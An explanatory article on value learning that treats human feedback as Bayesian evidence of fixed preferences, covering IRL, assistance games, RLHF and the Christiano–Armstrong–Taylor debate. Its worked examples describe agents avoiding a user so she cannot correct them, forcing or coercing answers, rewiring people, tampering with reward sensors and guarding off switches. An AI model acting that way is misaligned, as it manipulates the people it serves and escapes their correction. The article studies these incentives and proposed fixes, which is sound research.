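# Can human feedback be treated as truthful evidence of fixed preferences?

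## What does it mean to treat feedback as truthful evidence of fixed preferences?

In value learning, an artificial intelligence system infers from evidence what people want and acts on the inference, instead of receiving a complete goal from its designers. The evidence is feedback, which here means anything a person says, chooses or rates. Researchers took up the approach because goals are hard to write down correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A robot that learned from its owner's reactions might avoid this.

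A rating or a purchase has many causes, so a system can learn about preferences from it only by assuming something about how the two relate. The usual approach is to make the Bayesian assumption that the person's preferences are fixed before the system acts, and that whatever the person says or does is noisy but truthful evidence of them.

### The Bayesian update

Let θ (theta) stand for the person's latent preferences, the unobserved preferences that supposedly cause the feedback. Usually θ fixes a reward function, a rule that gives each course of events a number. The learner starts with a prior, P(θ), which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have. It also needs a response model, P(report | θ, situation), which gives the probability of each possible report for a person with those preferences in that situation. When a report arrives, Bayes' rule combines the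 two into a posterior, the learner's revised probabilities:

P(θ | report, situation) = P(report | θ, situation) × P(θ) / P(report | situation)

The denominator is the probability of the report averaged over every θ, weighted by the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one. The prior does not depend on the situation, so in this formula the preferences stay the same whatever circumstances the learner has brought about.

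Suppose a household assistant is learning whether someone prefers tea or coffee at breakfast. It begins at 50/50, and its response model assumes that people name the drink they prefer 80% of the time. The person says "coffee". The overall probability of that answer was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the posterior probability that they prefer coffee is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. A second "coffee" would raise it to about 94%, and a "tea" would return it to 50%. Updating on a second answer this way also requires that the two answers err independently given θ. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, impose the same condition when they multiply together the probabilities of several kinds of feedback. "Truthful" therefore has a rather weak meaning here. A single report may be wrong, but reports tend to be right and their errors are random.

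The assumption contains three claims, and each can fail while the others hold. The first is that the preferences are fixed, so nothing the learner does can change θ. The second is that reports reflect the preferences, perfectly or with noise. The third is that the learner's response model is correct, so this person really does name the preferred drink 80% of the time.

The breakfast case can go wrong in each of these ways. If the assistant serves coffee every morning for a month, the person may acquire a taste for it. Even if every answer was honest and the 80% figure was exact, an early "tea" would then be evidence of a taste the person has lost. Or the person may say "coffee" just to end the conversation, so that the answers carry no information about the preference. A learner whose response model allowed for this would correctly stay at 50/50, but one that kept the 80% figure would put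 the odds on coffee at more than a million to one after ten such answers. Finally, the person may name the preferred drink only 60% of the time when the model assumes 80%. These answers still carry information, but the learner becomes confident too quickly. Any mismatch between the response model and how people actually respond is called misspecification.

People who do not yet know what they like are a less obvious case. Someone's taste for durian may be stable but unknown to them until they have eaten some. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates such people choosing repeatedly among options and learning the value of each only by trying it. A robot assistant that correctly modeled how they learned improved the results of all four suboptimal learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the values and only made random errors could do worse than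 no assistant. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by the study's first author, says the project began with the thought that it is "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward function.

### Two standard response models

The 80% in the example was a stipulation. For real use a learner needs a rule that yields such figures for any set of options, and the most common one is Boltzmann choice. In the notation of Jeon and colleagues, with the grounding explained below:

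P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

C is the set of options open to the person, and c is the option they choose. The reward function r corresponds to θ. The "grounding function" ψ (psi) maps each option to the course of events it stands for. This is needed because an option may be a sentence or a button press, and the reward function can only score what a robot does. The number β (beta), zero or greater, sets how reliably the person picks the option they most prefer. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, about 80% with β = 1.39, and more than 99% with β = 5. When β is above zero, the person is less likely to choose the worse of two options the more their rewards differ.

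The grounding function lets the formula cover many kinds of feedback. When someone can switch a robot off, it maps pressing the button to the robot freezing where it is, and doing nothing to the robot carrying on. Pressing the button therefore counts as preferring the first behaviour to the second. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even the state of a room in the same way. For example, if a carpet shows no sign of being walked on, that is evidence that the people who live there have chosen not to walk on it. They justify the exponential form on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond how far the person falls short of the best option on average. That is a reason to use it when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that people err in this pattern. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the human may infer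 a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

A higher β is not always better. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied an equivalent setting while a simulated human chose demonstrations to teach a robot. The robot did best at intermediate values. At zero, its model assumes the human behaves randomly, so it learns nothing from the demonstrations. At very high values, the model assumes the human behaves perfectly. Many different preferences then predict the same path, so the demonstrator cannot signal which she holds.

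For a choice between two things, Boltzmann choice reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two items, and β is absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. A difference of 1.39 gives the 80% probability in the breakfast example.

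### Where the assumption sits in three methods

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, which amounts to reports that track preferences without noise. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a prior with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, so each action serves as a report in the update above. The more popular approach, set out in Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treats the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so counts poor actions as random mistakes. It produces a single reward function and has scaled to far larger problems than the full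 Bayesian version. Both approaches attribute all the demonstrations to one unchanging reward function. Gleave and Toyer stress that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Telling a person's mistakes from their preferences is a separate difficulty.

In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and the reward parameters θ. θ is drawn once, at the start, from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. The definition calls these parameters "static", so the game assumes fixed preferences. The response model is the human's policy, which gives the probability of each action given the state and θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relaxed the requirement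 that this policy be perfectly rational in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the model must still be accurate, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had handled fewer than 20. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built about 27% of the target structure and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from about 200 to 158. The simulated builder responds only to θ and the current state of the world and doesn't remember how the assistant has behaved, which is a convenient but strong simplification.

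Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of training AI assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three simultaneous processes. A policy, the system's rule for choosing actions, acts in its environment and learns to maximise predicted reward. A human compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the human's answers and supplies the predicted reward. The assumption enters through the reward model, because Christiano and colleagues treat reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward of each clip and fit the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. They also assume that the human answers at random 10% of the time, so the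 predicted probability of an answer never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. The method keeps only a best estimate averaged over several networks, rather than a posterior over θ, but it still assumes that a single reward function explains every answer, whether given early or late in training.

In that study, the assumption held up fairly well. On simulated robot tasks, answers from real people were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as answers computed from the true reward. But the conditions were easy, because the clips lasted only one or two seconds and the raters worked from a one- or two-sentence task description.

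Christiano and colleagues present their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish RLHF from assistance games more sharply. In RLHF as they describe it, the human is an outside source of feedback and the assistant has no incentive to stay uncertain about what the user wants, whereas in an assistance game the human is a second player and the assistant's uncertainty about her goal guides what it does next. Both descriptions are fair, since the two approaches model human responses in similar ways and differ mainly in how the system uses the answers.

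### Learning before acting and learning while acting

The simplest arrangement is for the robot to learn first and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. In the learning phase, she makes two items while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It starts with every value of θ equally likely, and it expects her to make two staples if θ is below one third, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. When she makes two staples, the robot's posterior becomes uniform between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. Its best plan is to act as though θ were one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth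 15, so it makes 90 staples.

The preferences a robot infers from an action depend on its response model. If the robot expects her to make whichever pair she values most, it will infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose her θ is 0.49. Two staples are then worth slightly more to her than one of each, 1.02 against 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to produce 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to produce 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by making one of each. A fully cooperative person who understands how the robot learns thus has a reason to depart from the behaviour it expects, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

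In this game the robot cannot affect what the human makes, because it receives all the evidence before its first move. The same is true of a system that learns from a closed archive of past choices, at least within one run, though its behaviour may still influence the archive from which designers train its successor. When a system learns while it acts, its actions become part of the situation in P(report | θ, situation), so they affect which reports it receives. It can ask a question, or try something and watch the reaction, and it may also steer the answers.

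Learning while acting has drawbacks even without steering. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* lists among the field's practical hazards choosing actions with a learned utility function (in essence a reward function) before the estimate has converged. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues measure success in repeated games by comparing the total reward over all rounds, including those with early mistakes, with what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

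Learning everything in advance also causes problems. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the resulting agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. The early comparisons covered only early play, so the reward model had no data on the agent's later behaviour. Gathering comparisons throughout training worked better, but it also meant that the policy's behaviour determined which clips the human judged.

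## Why might a learner try to steer the answers it gets?

A system that learns while it acts can influence the feedback it receives, but it needs a reason to use that influence. Whether it has one depends on how it values a future in which someone corrects it. Early writers on value learning explored this with small examples in which the learner plans ahead and predicts how an answer would change its own later behaviour. Manipulation in these examples is therefore deliberate. The learner picks an action because it expects the action to change what people report or want by some means other than informing them. Avoiding a question so as not to get the answer is a milder way of steering.

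### Judging the future by the current best guess

Paul Christiano, the first author of the RLHF study described above, gives an example in an article on the website Arbital. A robot has to deliver an item from a store and is unsure whether the user wants it at home or at the office. It assigns a 60% probability to home and 40% to office, and the reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one. The robot follows an obvious procedure based on IRL: it finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then takes the action that maximises that function. It therefore heads for her home. One possible route passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch, and she will correct the robot if she sees it going the wrong way.

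Meeting the user should help the robot, but the procedure gives it a reason to avoid her. The robot's current reward function scores a home delivery as 1 and an office delivery as 0. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect it to the office, so that route is worth 0.6, while a route that avoids her is worth 1. The robot will therefore accept any detour that lowers its score by less than 0.4. Averaging over both reward functions, instead of picking the likelier one, weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. A home delivery is then worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4, so passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for avoiding her.

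Making the robot less perceptive does not help much. Christiano points out that a robot that ignored feedback would keep going to the house however much the user protested, and would still take the detour if she might switch it off. A robot that failed to foresee changes in its own values could, in other cases, go in circles forever. Neither robot would go and find the user to ask what she wants. The essay *Value learners and wireheading* describes a version with a drone carrying a sandwich. The drone assigns equal odds to home and work being the right destination, and can find out which it is for a small penalty. By its present values, either destination is worth 0.5, so finding out has no benefit.

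Stuart Armstrong gave a starker version in *Cake, or death!* (2012). An agent gives equal probability to two reward functions. One awards a point for every cake it gives someone, the other a point for every death it causes. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right. The answer would remove all its doubt. But the agent judges the results of asking by its current values, which weight both functions equally, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and making one cake or hearing "death" and causing three deaths, which is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

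Armstrong calls this the naive cake-or-death problem, and the delivery robot has the same fault. Both machines correctly predict that they will act on better information later, but they evaluate those later actions by their current values.

### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey had already described an agent that can avoid this mistake in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His agent has a pool of possible reward functions and a rule that gives each one a probability, based on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. To evaluate an action a, it considers every complete history h that might follow:

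value(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ], where the outer sum runs over histories h and the inner sum over reward functions R

The term in square brackets is the average score of a history across the reward functions, weighted by the probability each would have at the end of that history. Those probabilities depend on observations the agent has not made yet. Christiano stresses this because a robot that conditioned only on past observations would be following the naive procedure.

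For the delivery robot, passing the restaurant now leads to two possible histories. With probability 60%, the user lets it carry on, so home is the right destination and delivering there scores 1. With probability 40%, she redirects it, so the office is right and delivering there scores 1. The route past the restaurant is therefore worth 1, and the detour is worth 0.6. The robot would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user, the same amount it would previously have given up to avoid her. The same change repairs the naive cake-or-death problem. Asking leads to either one cake worth 1 or three deaths worth 3, an average of 2, compared with 1.5 for not asking.

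Dewey's robot has one objective throughout, and only its beliefs change. It treats what the user wants as a fact to be learned, like the location of the restaurant, so a well-known theorem about learning facts applies. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit I. J. Good with proving in 1967 that free information cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. They prove a similar result for agents that work out their own values more precisely before acting, provided the agents do not expect their preference rankings to change. Good's theorem also requires that the information be free and that the agent's actions not alter the probabilities of the states it is learning about. If its actions do alter them, more information can make the agent worse off by its own standards.

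Dewey's calculation is also impractical outside small problems, because no machine can go through every possible future. Approximating it can bring back the original fault. *Value learners and wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent cares about what happens up to a certain moment, but after one step its successor will care about what happens up to a slightly later one. The present agent doesn't want its values to change in this way, so it has a reason to modify itself to prevent it.

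### When the answer defines what is right

In Dewey's formula, the designers must supply P(R | h). Suppose they make home delivery correct whenever the user says "home". In a 2016 exchange with Christiano, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, Armstrong adds to the delivery example an energy penalty for going to the office. If the penalty is, say, 0.3 and the user has a 0.6 chance of answering "home", an honest question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Forcing the user to say "home" is worth 1, so a robot that judges its actions by its future values, as Dewey recommended, has a reason to dictate the answer. Christiano replied that this would be a strange model to write down. In the usual model, he said, a person's words are effects of preferences that already exist, and the robot cannot change those preferences by forcing the words.

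Armstrong described this kind of failure in 2012 as the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. Suppose the agent can make one cake or three deaths, and has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adds the opposite case. If the agent could make three cakes or one death, it would sacrifice some reward to get someone to confirm "cake".

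The agent's values change when it hears the answer, but not when it only knows what the answer would be. Armstrong compares such an agent to a child who doesn't ask whether eating cookies is bad. A Bayesian cannot treat ordinary facts this way. If an observation will come out as o or not-o, the expected probability of a hypothesis H afterwards is P(H | o) × P(o) + P(H | not-o) × P(not-o), which equals P(H). Someone certain of the result has already updated on it. Armstrong wants values to have the same property. Whatever action the agent takes, the expected later probability that a reward function is correct must equal its probability now. A question can still move that probability from 50% to 0 or 100%, if the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

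A commenter on the 2012 post thought the difficulty came from Armstrong's definition of a possible world. Under that definition, a world in which the agent never asks doesn't include what the programmer would have answered, so the agent's foreknowledge has no bearing on its values there. If a world also includes what would happen under each of the agent's other choices, an agent that can predict the answer "cake" already knows it is in a world where cake is right, and the puzzle seems to disappear. This is a good objection to the example as stated, but it doesn't help when the agent can change what the programmer would say.

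Armstrong found in 2014 that his condition was still too weak, and called the remaining case ultra-sophisticated cake or death. In the 2015 version one of the two products is easy, so the agent can make three of it, and the other is hard, so it can make only one. The agent doesn't yet know which is which, but it will find out before it acts. With its values evenly divided it plans to make three of the easy product, worth 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to say that the moral product is the hard one. Once the agent hears this it will make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the message leaves cake and death at 50% each, and the condition holds. The change is in the conditional probabilities. Given that cake is easy, the probability that cake is right falls from 50% to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact F:

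expected P(R is correct | F) after action a = P(R is correct | F) now

An agent that satisfies this condition and knows what the source would say already plans to make the hard product, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source's answer.

Armstrong calls the behaviour in these examples motivated value selection, in which an agent's current values partly dictate its future ones because it manipulates the process by which it learns them. He notes that it could do this without force, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or phrasing the question ambiguously. It could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people tend to respond differently to diverting a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples could collect the ones that lead to the conclusion its current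 values favour. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

Two conditions rule all this out for agents that weigh reward functions by probability. The agent must judge its future actions by its future values, and it must satisfy the equality above for every fact. Such an agent will never avoid learning that requires no sacrifice, and it will seek information about values only to make better decisions. But Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets these conditions. He also suspects that requiring the equality to hold for every fact may be too strict to be useful.

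*Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing a proposed design by imagining that the system has a button that can rewrite human brains. If pressing the button would raise the system's expected score, the design has a problem, even if the system's only job is to pick out pictures of the digit 9. As a fix, the essay proposes having the system predict its future updates with a model that leaves out the influence of its own actions on them. This removes the incentive to press the button but requires what the essay calls "a sort of weird doublethink", since the system plans with a model that may contradict what it otherwise knows.

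### Learning preferences about the process

Christiano's other repair does not need Dewey's calculation. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, the user would obviously say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns where she wants her parcel. It then stays on the route past the restaurant because she would disapprove of the detour, and it looks for her when it predicts that she would want to be consulted. The value of information still affects what the robot does, but through the user's opinion of what it should do.

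Here the robot is no longer quite learning her values, because she has no fundamental interest in how a delivery robot reasons. Christiano describes what it learns as closer to robust instructions. He finds Dewey's approach more intuitively attractive and this one more ad hoc, but this one is much easier to adapt to machines with limited memory that can only approximate Bayesian inference. He thinks both are viable and at least one is necessary, and he became much more optimistic about controlling AI once he took preferences about process seriously.

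The repair works in the restaurant because the detour is easy to recognise and nobody would approve of it. A slightly leading question is harder to catch. The robot has to predict that the user would disapprove of a method she may never have thought about, and if it learns from her approval, it may be able to influence her approval too. In the 2016 exchange, Armstrong said he was "pretty sure" that approval-based methods also let the learner's actions affect the values it learns.

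### Compensating an agent for a change of values

Armstrong could not say how to build an agent that meets his conditions, so he turned to one that has nothing to gain from breaking them. He had used the idea in 2010 to stop an AI from guarding its off switch, by adjusting its reward to be the same whether or not the shutdown signal got through. *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) extends the idea to changes of values and illustrates it with a charity donor. She gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If another person offers to give £9 to the malaria charity, she can switch her own £10 to Oxfam and be exactly as satisfied as before, so she has no reason to resist or seek the switch.

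An artificial agent can receive the compensation directly in reward. Let u be its current reward function and v the one that an authorised signal tells it to adopt. At the change, its total reward U goes from u plus a constant to:

U = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change does not happen) + the same constant

In the delivery example, u is the reward for home delivery and v is the reward for office delivery minus the energy penalty of 0.3. If nobody corrects the robot, it expects 1. If the user corrects it, it expects 0.7 from v, loses 0.7 through the first adjustment and gains 1 through the second. The total is again 1, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding her or forcing her answer. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises u until the change and v afterwards, without planning for the transition. He sends the signal through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking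 it permanently, so that "the change does not happen" has a definite meaning.

The scheme has to subtract the expected value of the new reward function, v. Suppose v is the old function, u, plus 10 points. The agent would behave the same under either, but if the scheme subtracted the expected value of u, the agent would gain 10 points from the change and would give up as many as 10 points to bring it about.

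Compensation also removes the reason to learn. Dewey's robot would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user, but the indifferent robot would give up nothing, because a correction is worth no more to it than silence. One reader of the 2014 post complained that the approach "just makes the AI hold still" while people force values into it. Another argued that ordinary Bayesian uncertainty about values already accounts correctly for the benefit of learning, and that Armstrong was giving up a well-understood method for something improvised. Armstrong replies that a strong desire to improve one's values is dangerous, because nobody knows how an agent would pursue it. He would rather begin with indifference and add an adjustable desire to learn. That would make the agent less indifferent, but he expects designers to be able to estimate by how much.

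An indifferent agent will also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, because the compensation cancels any effect on its later rewards. Armstrong cites work with Nate Soares and others showing that such an agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents without that mechanism. Compensation also has no bearing on whether an authorised change is good.

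Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe another method, which replaces the actual answer with a hypothetical one. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and it later serves at the bar. It loses a point each time it asks for ID and each time a human spot check, done on 1% of guests, catches it in a mistake. At the bar, it earns a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. The wristband stands for the user's answer. The robot gives one to everybody, because even when a guest looks, and probably is, too young, giving a wristband earns it about 0.99 points on average and refusing earns it 0.

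Armstrong and O'Rourke repair this by making the reward for a drink depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. That depends only on the guest's age, which the robot cannot alter, so it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Unlike the compensated agent, it also has a reason to find out guests' ages. The one-point penalty for checking an ID is too high, but the robot would check if the penalty were less than a third of a point. The drawback is that real wristbands no longer control whom the robot serves. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is therefore no use when people want the actual event to control the agent.

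## Does believing that preferences are fixed remove the reason to manipulate?

Indifference and hypothetical answers address the problem of a learner that can gain by controlling what it will later value. Christiano doubted that an ordinary Bayesian learner could gain this way, and he and Armstrong argued about it in September 2016. The argument began when Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, claimed that assistance games do not avoid the problem. Suppose the robot in such a game models the human as perfectly rational and can predict and control what she does. Armstrong argued that it could then force her to confirm, in words or actions, that a reward function that is especially easy to maximise is correct.

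He did not think a subtler model of human error would help, because the robot could corrupt the learning of that model too. For example, it might notice that a person standing on a transparent balcony believes she is safe but reacts as if she were in danger. Although this could help an honest learner understand people better, a robot with a reason to distort its conclusions could use it to make it harder to distinguish her knowledge, biases and preferences.

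In the comments, Christiano and another researcher, Jessica Taylor, disagreed with Armstrong about whether a learner that treats preferences as fixed would ever choose an action because it expects the action to change what people say or want. Manipulation here involves intent, as in the earlier examples.

### Why steering seems to gain nothing

Taylor objected that the assistance game treats the human's true reward function as a historical fact, so the robot could not expect to alter it. Christiano made the same point in remarking that people's words are effects of preferences they already have.

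He then considered a badly wrong model to test whether the argument depended on accuracy. Suppose the designer specifies that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and the machine could easily get someone to say it. On Armstrong's account, the machine should do so if death is easier to achieve than what the person actually wants. Christiano replied that a machine would believe the words only if it did not recognise its own effect on them, and then it would have no reason to act in order to produce them. In his view, believing that people report fixed preferences with perfect reliability amounts to believing that nobody can influence their reports. He said he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong described.

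For the delivery robot, asking an honest question was worth 0.88. Armstrong's version took the user's answer as the definition of the right destination, so it valued forcing her to say "home" at 1. Christiano's version distinguishes what she says from what she wants. If it knows that force would make her say "home" whatever she wants, her answer gives it no information. The odds stay at 60/40, and its best plan, delivering to her home, is worth only 0.6. If it wrongly believes that force has no effect on her answer, it expects her to say "home" 60% of the time however much force it uses. It then values forcing her at 0.88, the same as asking, minus any extra effort.

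Christiano allowed two exceptions. A designer could write the rule for updating by hand, such as "whatever the user says is right," instead of deriving it from a model of how people come to say things. Or the designer could model preferences as effects of the machine's actions. He didn't think people would do either.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Behind Christiano's argument is the property of Bayesian updating that Armstrong wanted values to share, called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose the learner takes action a and then receives a report. The probability that it expects to assign afterwards to preferences θ is:

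Σ P(report | a) × P(θ | report, a) = Σ P(report | a) × P(report | θ, a) × P(θ) / P(report | a)

= P(θ) × Σ P(report | θ, a) = P(θ)

The sums run over all possible reports. The first line applies Bayes' rule. In the second, P(report | a) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to one. The learner therefore cannot expect any action to raise or lower its confidence on average.

This derivation fails in both of Christiano's exceptions. It uses P(θ) rather than P(θ | a), which is correct only if the action doesn't affect preferences. P(report | a) cancels only if the learner predicts reports with the same model it uses to interpret them, which a hand-written rule doesn't guarantee. But the derivation doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate, which is why Christiano could make his point with an absurd model of people.

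In Taylor's numerical example, a machine can give someone heroin, and its prior probability that they like heroin is 40%. Receiving heroin is worth 5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who dislikes it, and not receiving it is worth 0. Afterwards the person says whether they like it, and the machine assigns an 80% probability to the answer being right, whether or not it gave them the drug.

The machine estimates the value of giving heroin as 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. It expects to hear "like" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That answer would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or 8/11, while "dislike" would lower it to 0.08 / 0.56, or 1/7. The average, 0.44 × 8/11 + 0.56 × 1/7, is still 40%. The estimated value of giving heroin would be about +2.3 after "like" and −3.6 after "dislike", which again averages −1. The machine therefore does not give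 the heroin.

In reality the drug might make almost anyone ask for more, but Taylor's machine predicts that the person will say "dislike" 56% of the time even after receiving it. Because this forecast is wrong, the machine finds no way to obtain a favourable answer. The result changes under Christiano's second exception. If the model assumed that heroin raises the chance that the person likes it from 40% to 95%, giving it would be worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5, and the machine would give it.

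A learner can satisfy the conservation property and still mistreat people. Armstrong credited Taylor with an example of this, and his post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* includes a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. Suppose the delivery robot treats whatever the user says as right, and has a device that makes her say "home" with probability 60% and "office" otherwise. Using the device leaves the expected probability of "home" unchanged and is worth 0.88, the same as asking her. If asking takes longer, the robot will use the device. An accurate response model would protect her in this case. A robot that distinguishes her words from her wishes and knows that the device makes her answers random has no use for it, because those answers carry no information.

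### The incentive to get better answers

If preferences are fixed, the learner's only reason to influence reports is to make them more informative. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for agents that try to maximise the user's true reward function and treat data from the user as evidence about it. They use a diagram of causes and effects to show that if the data can affect rewards only through the agent's later decisions, the agent can benefit from the data only by improving those decisions.

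Their result requires that the data not directly affect the rest of the world, that it carry no information about how the world works, and that the rewards not depend on the data itself. If other people could read the user's answers and react to them, for instance, the first condition would fail, and the agent might have an incentive to change the answers to influence that reaction. When all three conditions hold, the data is useful to the agent only as information about the user's reward function. Such a learning process is uninfluenceable because the agent can learn what the reward function is but cannot change it.

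Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user or overwrite it by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it receives, overwrites the function so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. An agent that treats the user's correction as trustworthy evidence goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds.

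An agent that wants better information might forcefully interrogate the user, as Everitt and colleagues recognise. We can use Taylor's numbers to see how strong this incentive could be. If the machine can ask before it decides, it will give heroin after "like" and not after "dislike", so asking is worth 0.44 × 25/11, or 1. If an interrogation could make the answer perfectly reliable, the value would rise to 0.4 × 5, or 2. The machine would therefore gain 1 unit from such an interrogation, and would accept any method that it expected to do less harm than that. Forcing a true answer out of someone still changes what they say by means other than informing them. Christiano's argument removes the reason to push reports towards a favoured answer, but not every reason to put pressure on people.

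### A learner with two models

Taylor next tried to work out what kind of machine Armstrong had in mind. She suggested one that keeps two models of people. The first, P, predicts what they will do and does it well. The second, Q, contains the prior over reward functions and the assumption about how people report them, and the machine uses it to interpret what they do. The score of an action is:

score(a) = Σ P(report | a) × [ Σ Q(U | report, a) × U(outcome) ]

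The outer sum runs over reports and the inner sum over reward functions U. The formula is shorter because it assumes that the action and the report determine the outcome.

Suppose that Q is the model from Taylor's heroin example, while P correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say "like". The machine predicts that Q will then put the probability of liking heroin at 8/11. It therefore scores giving heroin at 8/11 × 5 − 3/11 × 5 = 25/11, or about +2.3, compared with 0 for not giving it, so it gives the heroin. P doesn't need to be certain, because the score is positive whenever P gives "like" a probability above 11/18, or about 61%.

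The machine predicts reports with P but interprets them with Q, so P(report | a) no longer cancels in the derivation. Q's updates are Bayesian under Q, but under P they are an arbitrary rule for turning words into values. The two-model machine therefore falls under Christiano's first exception. Taylor called the design really weird and inconsistent with the literature on IRL and assistance games. She added that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated it as a good way to learn human values.

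Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had described such an agent four months earlier, mainly to show what goes wrong. Their agent treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown true reward function. In one example, it plays chess and believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. It can also reach a neutral position, worth 0 on either hypothesis, and it can alter its sensor to always show a reward of 1. If it loses and the sensor shows 1, only the hypothesis that losing is worth +1 fits, so the agent would become certain of it. The agent therefore values losing and altering the sensor at 1 and chooses that plan, even though under its prior a loss is worth −1/3.

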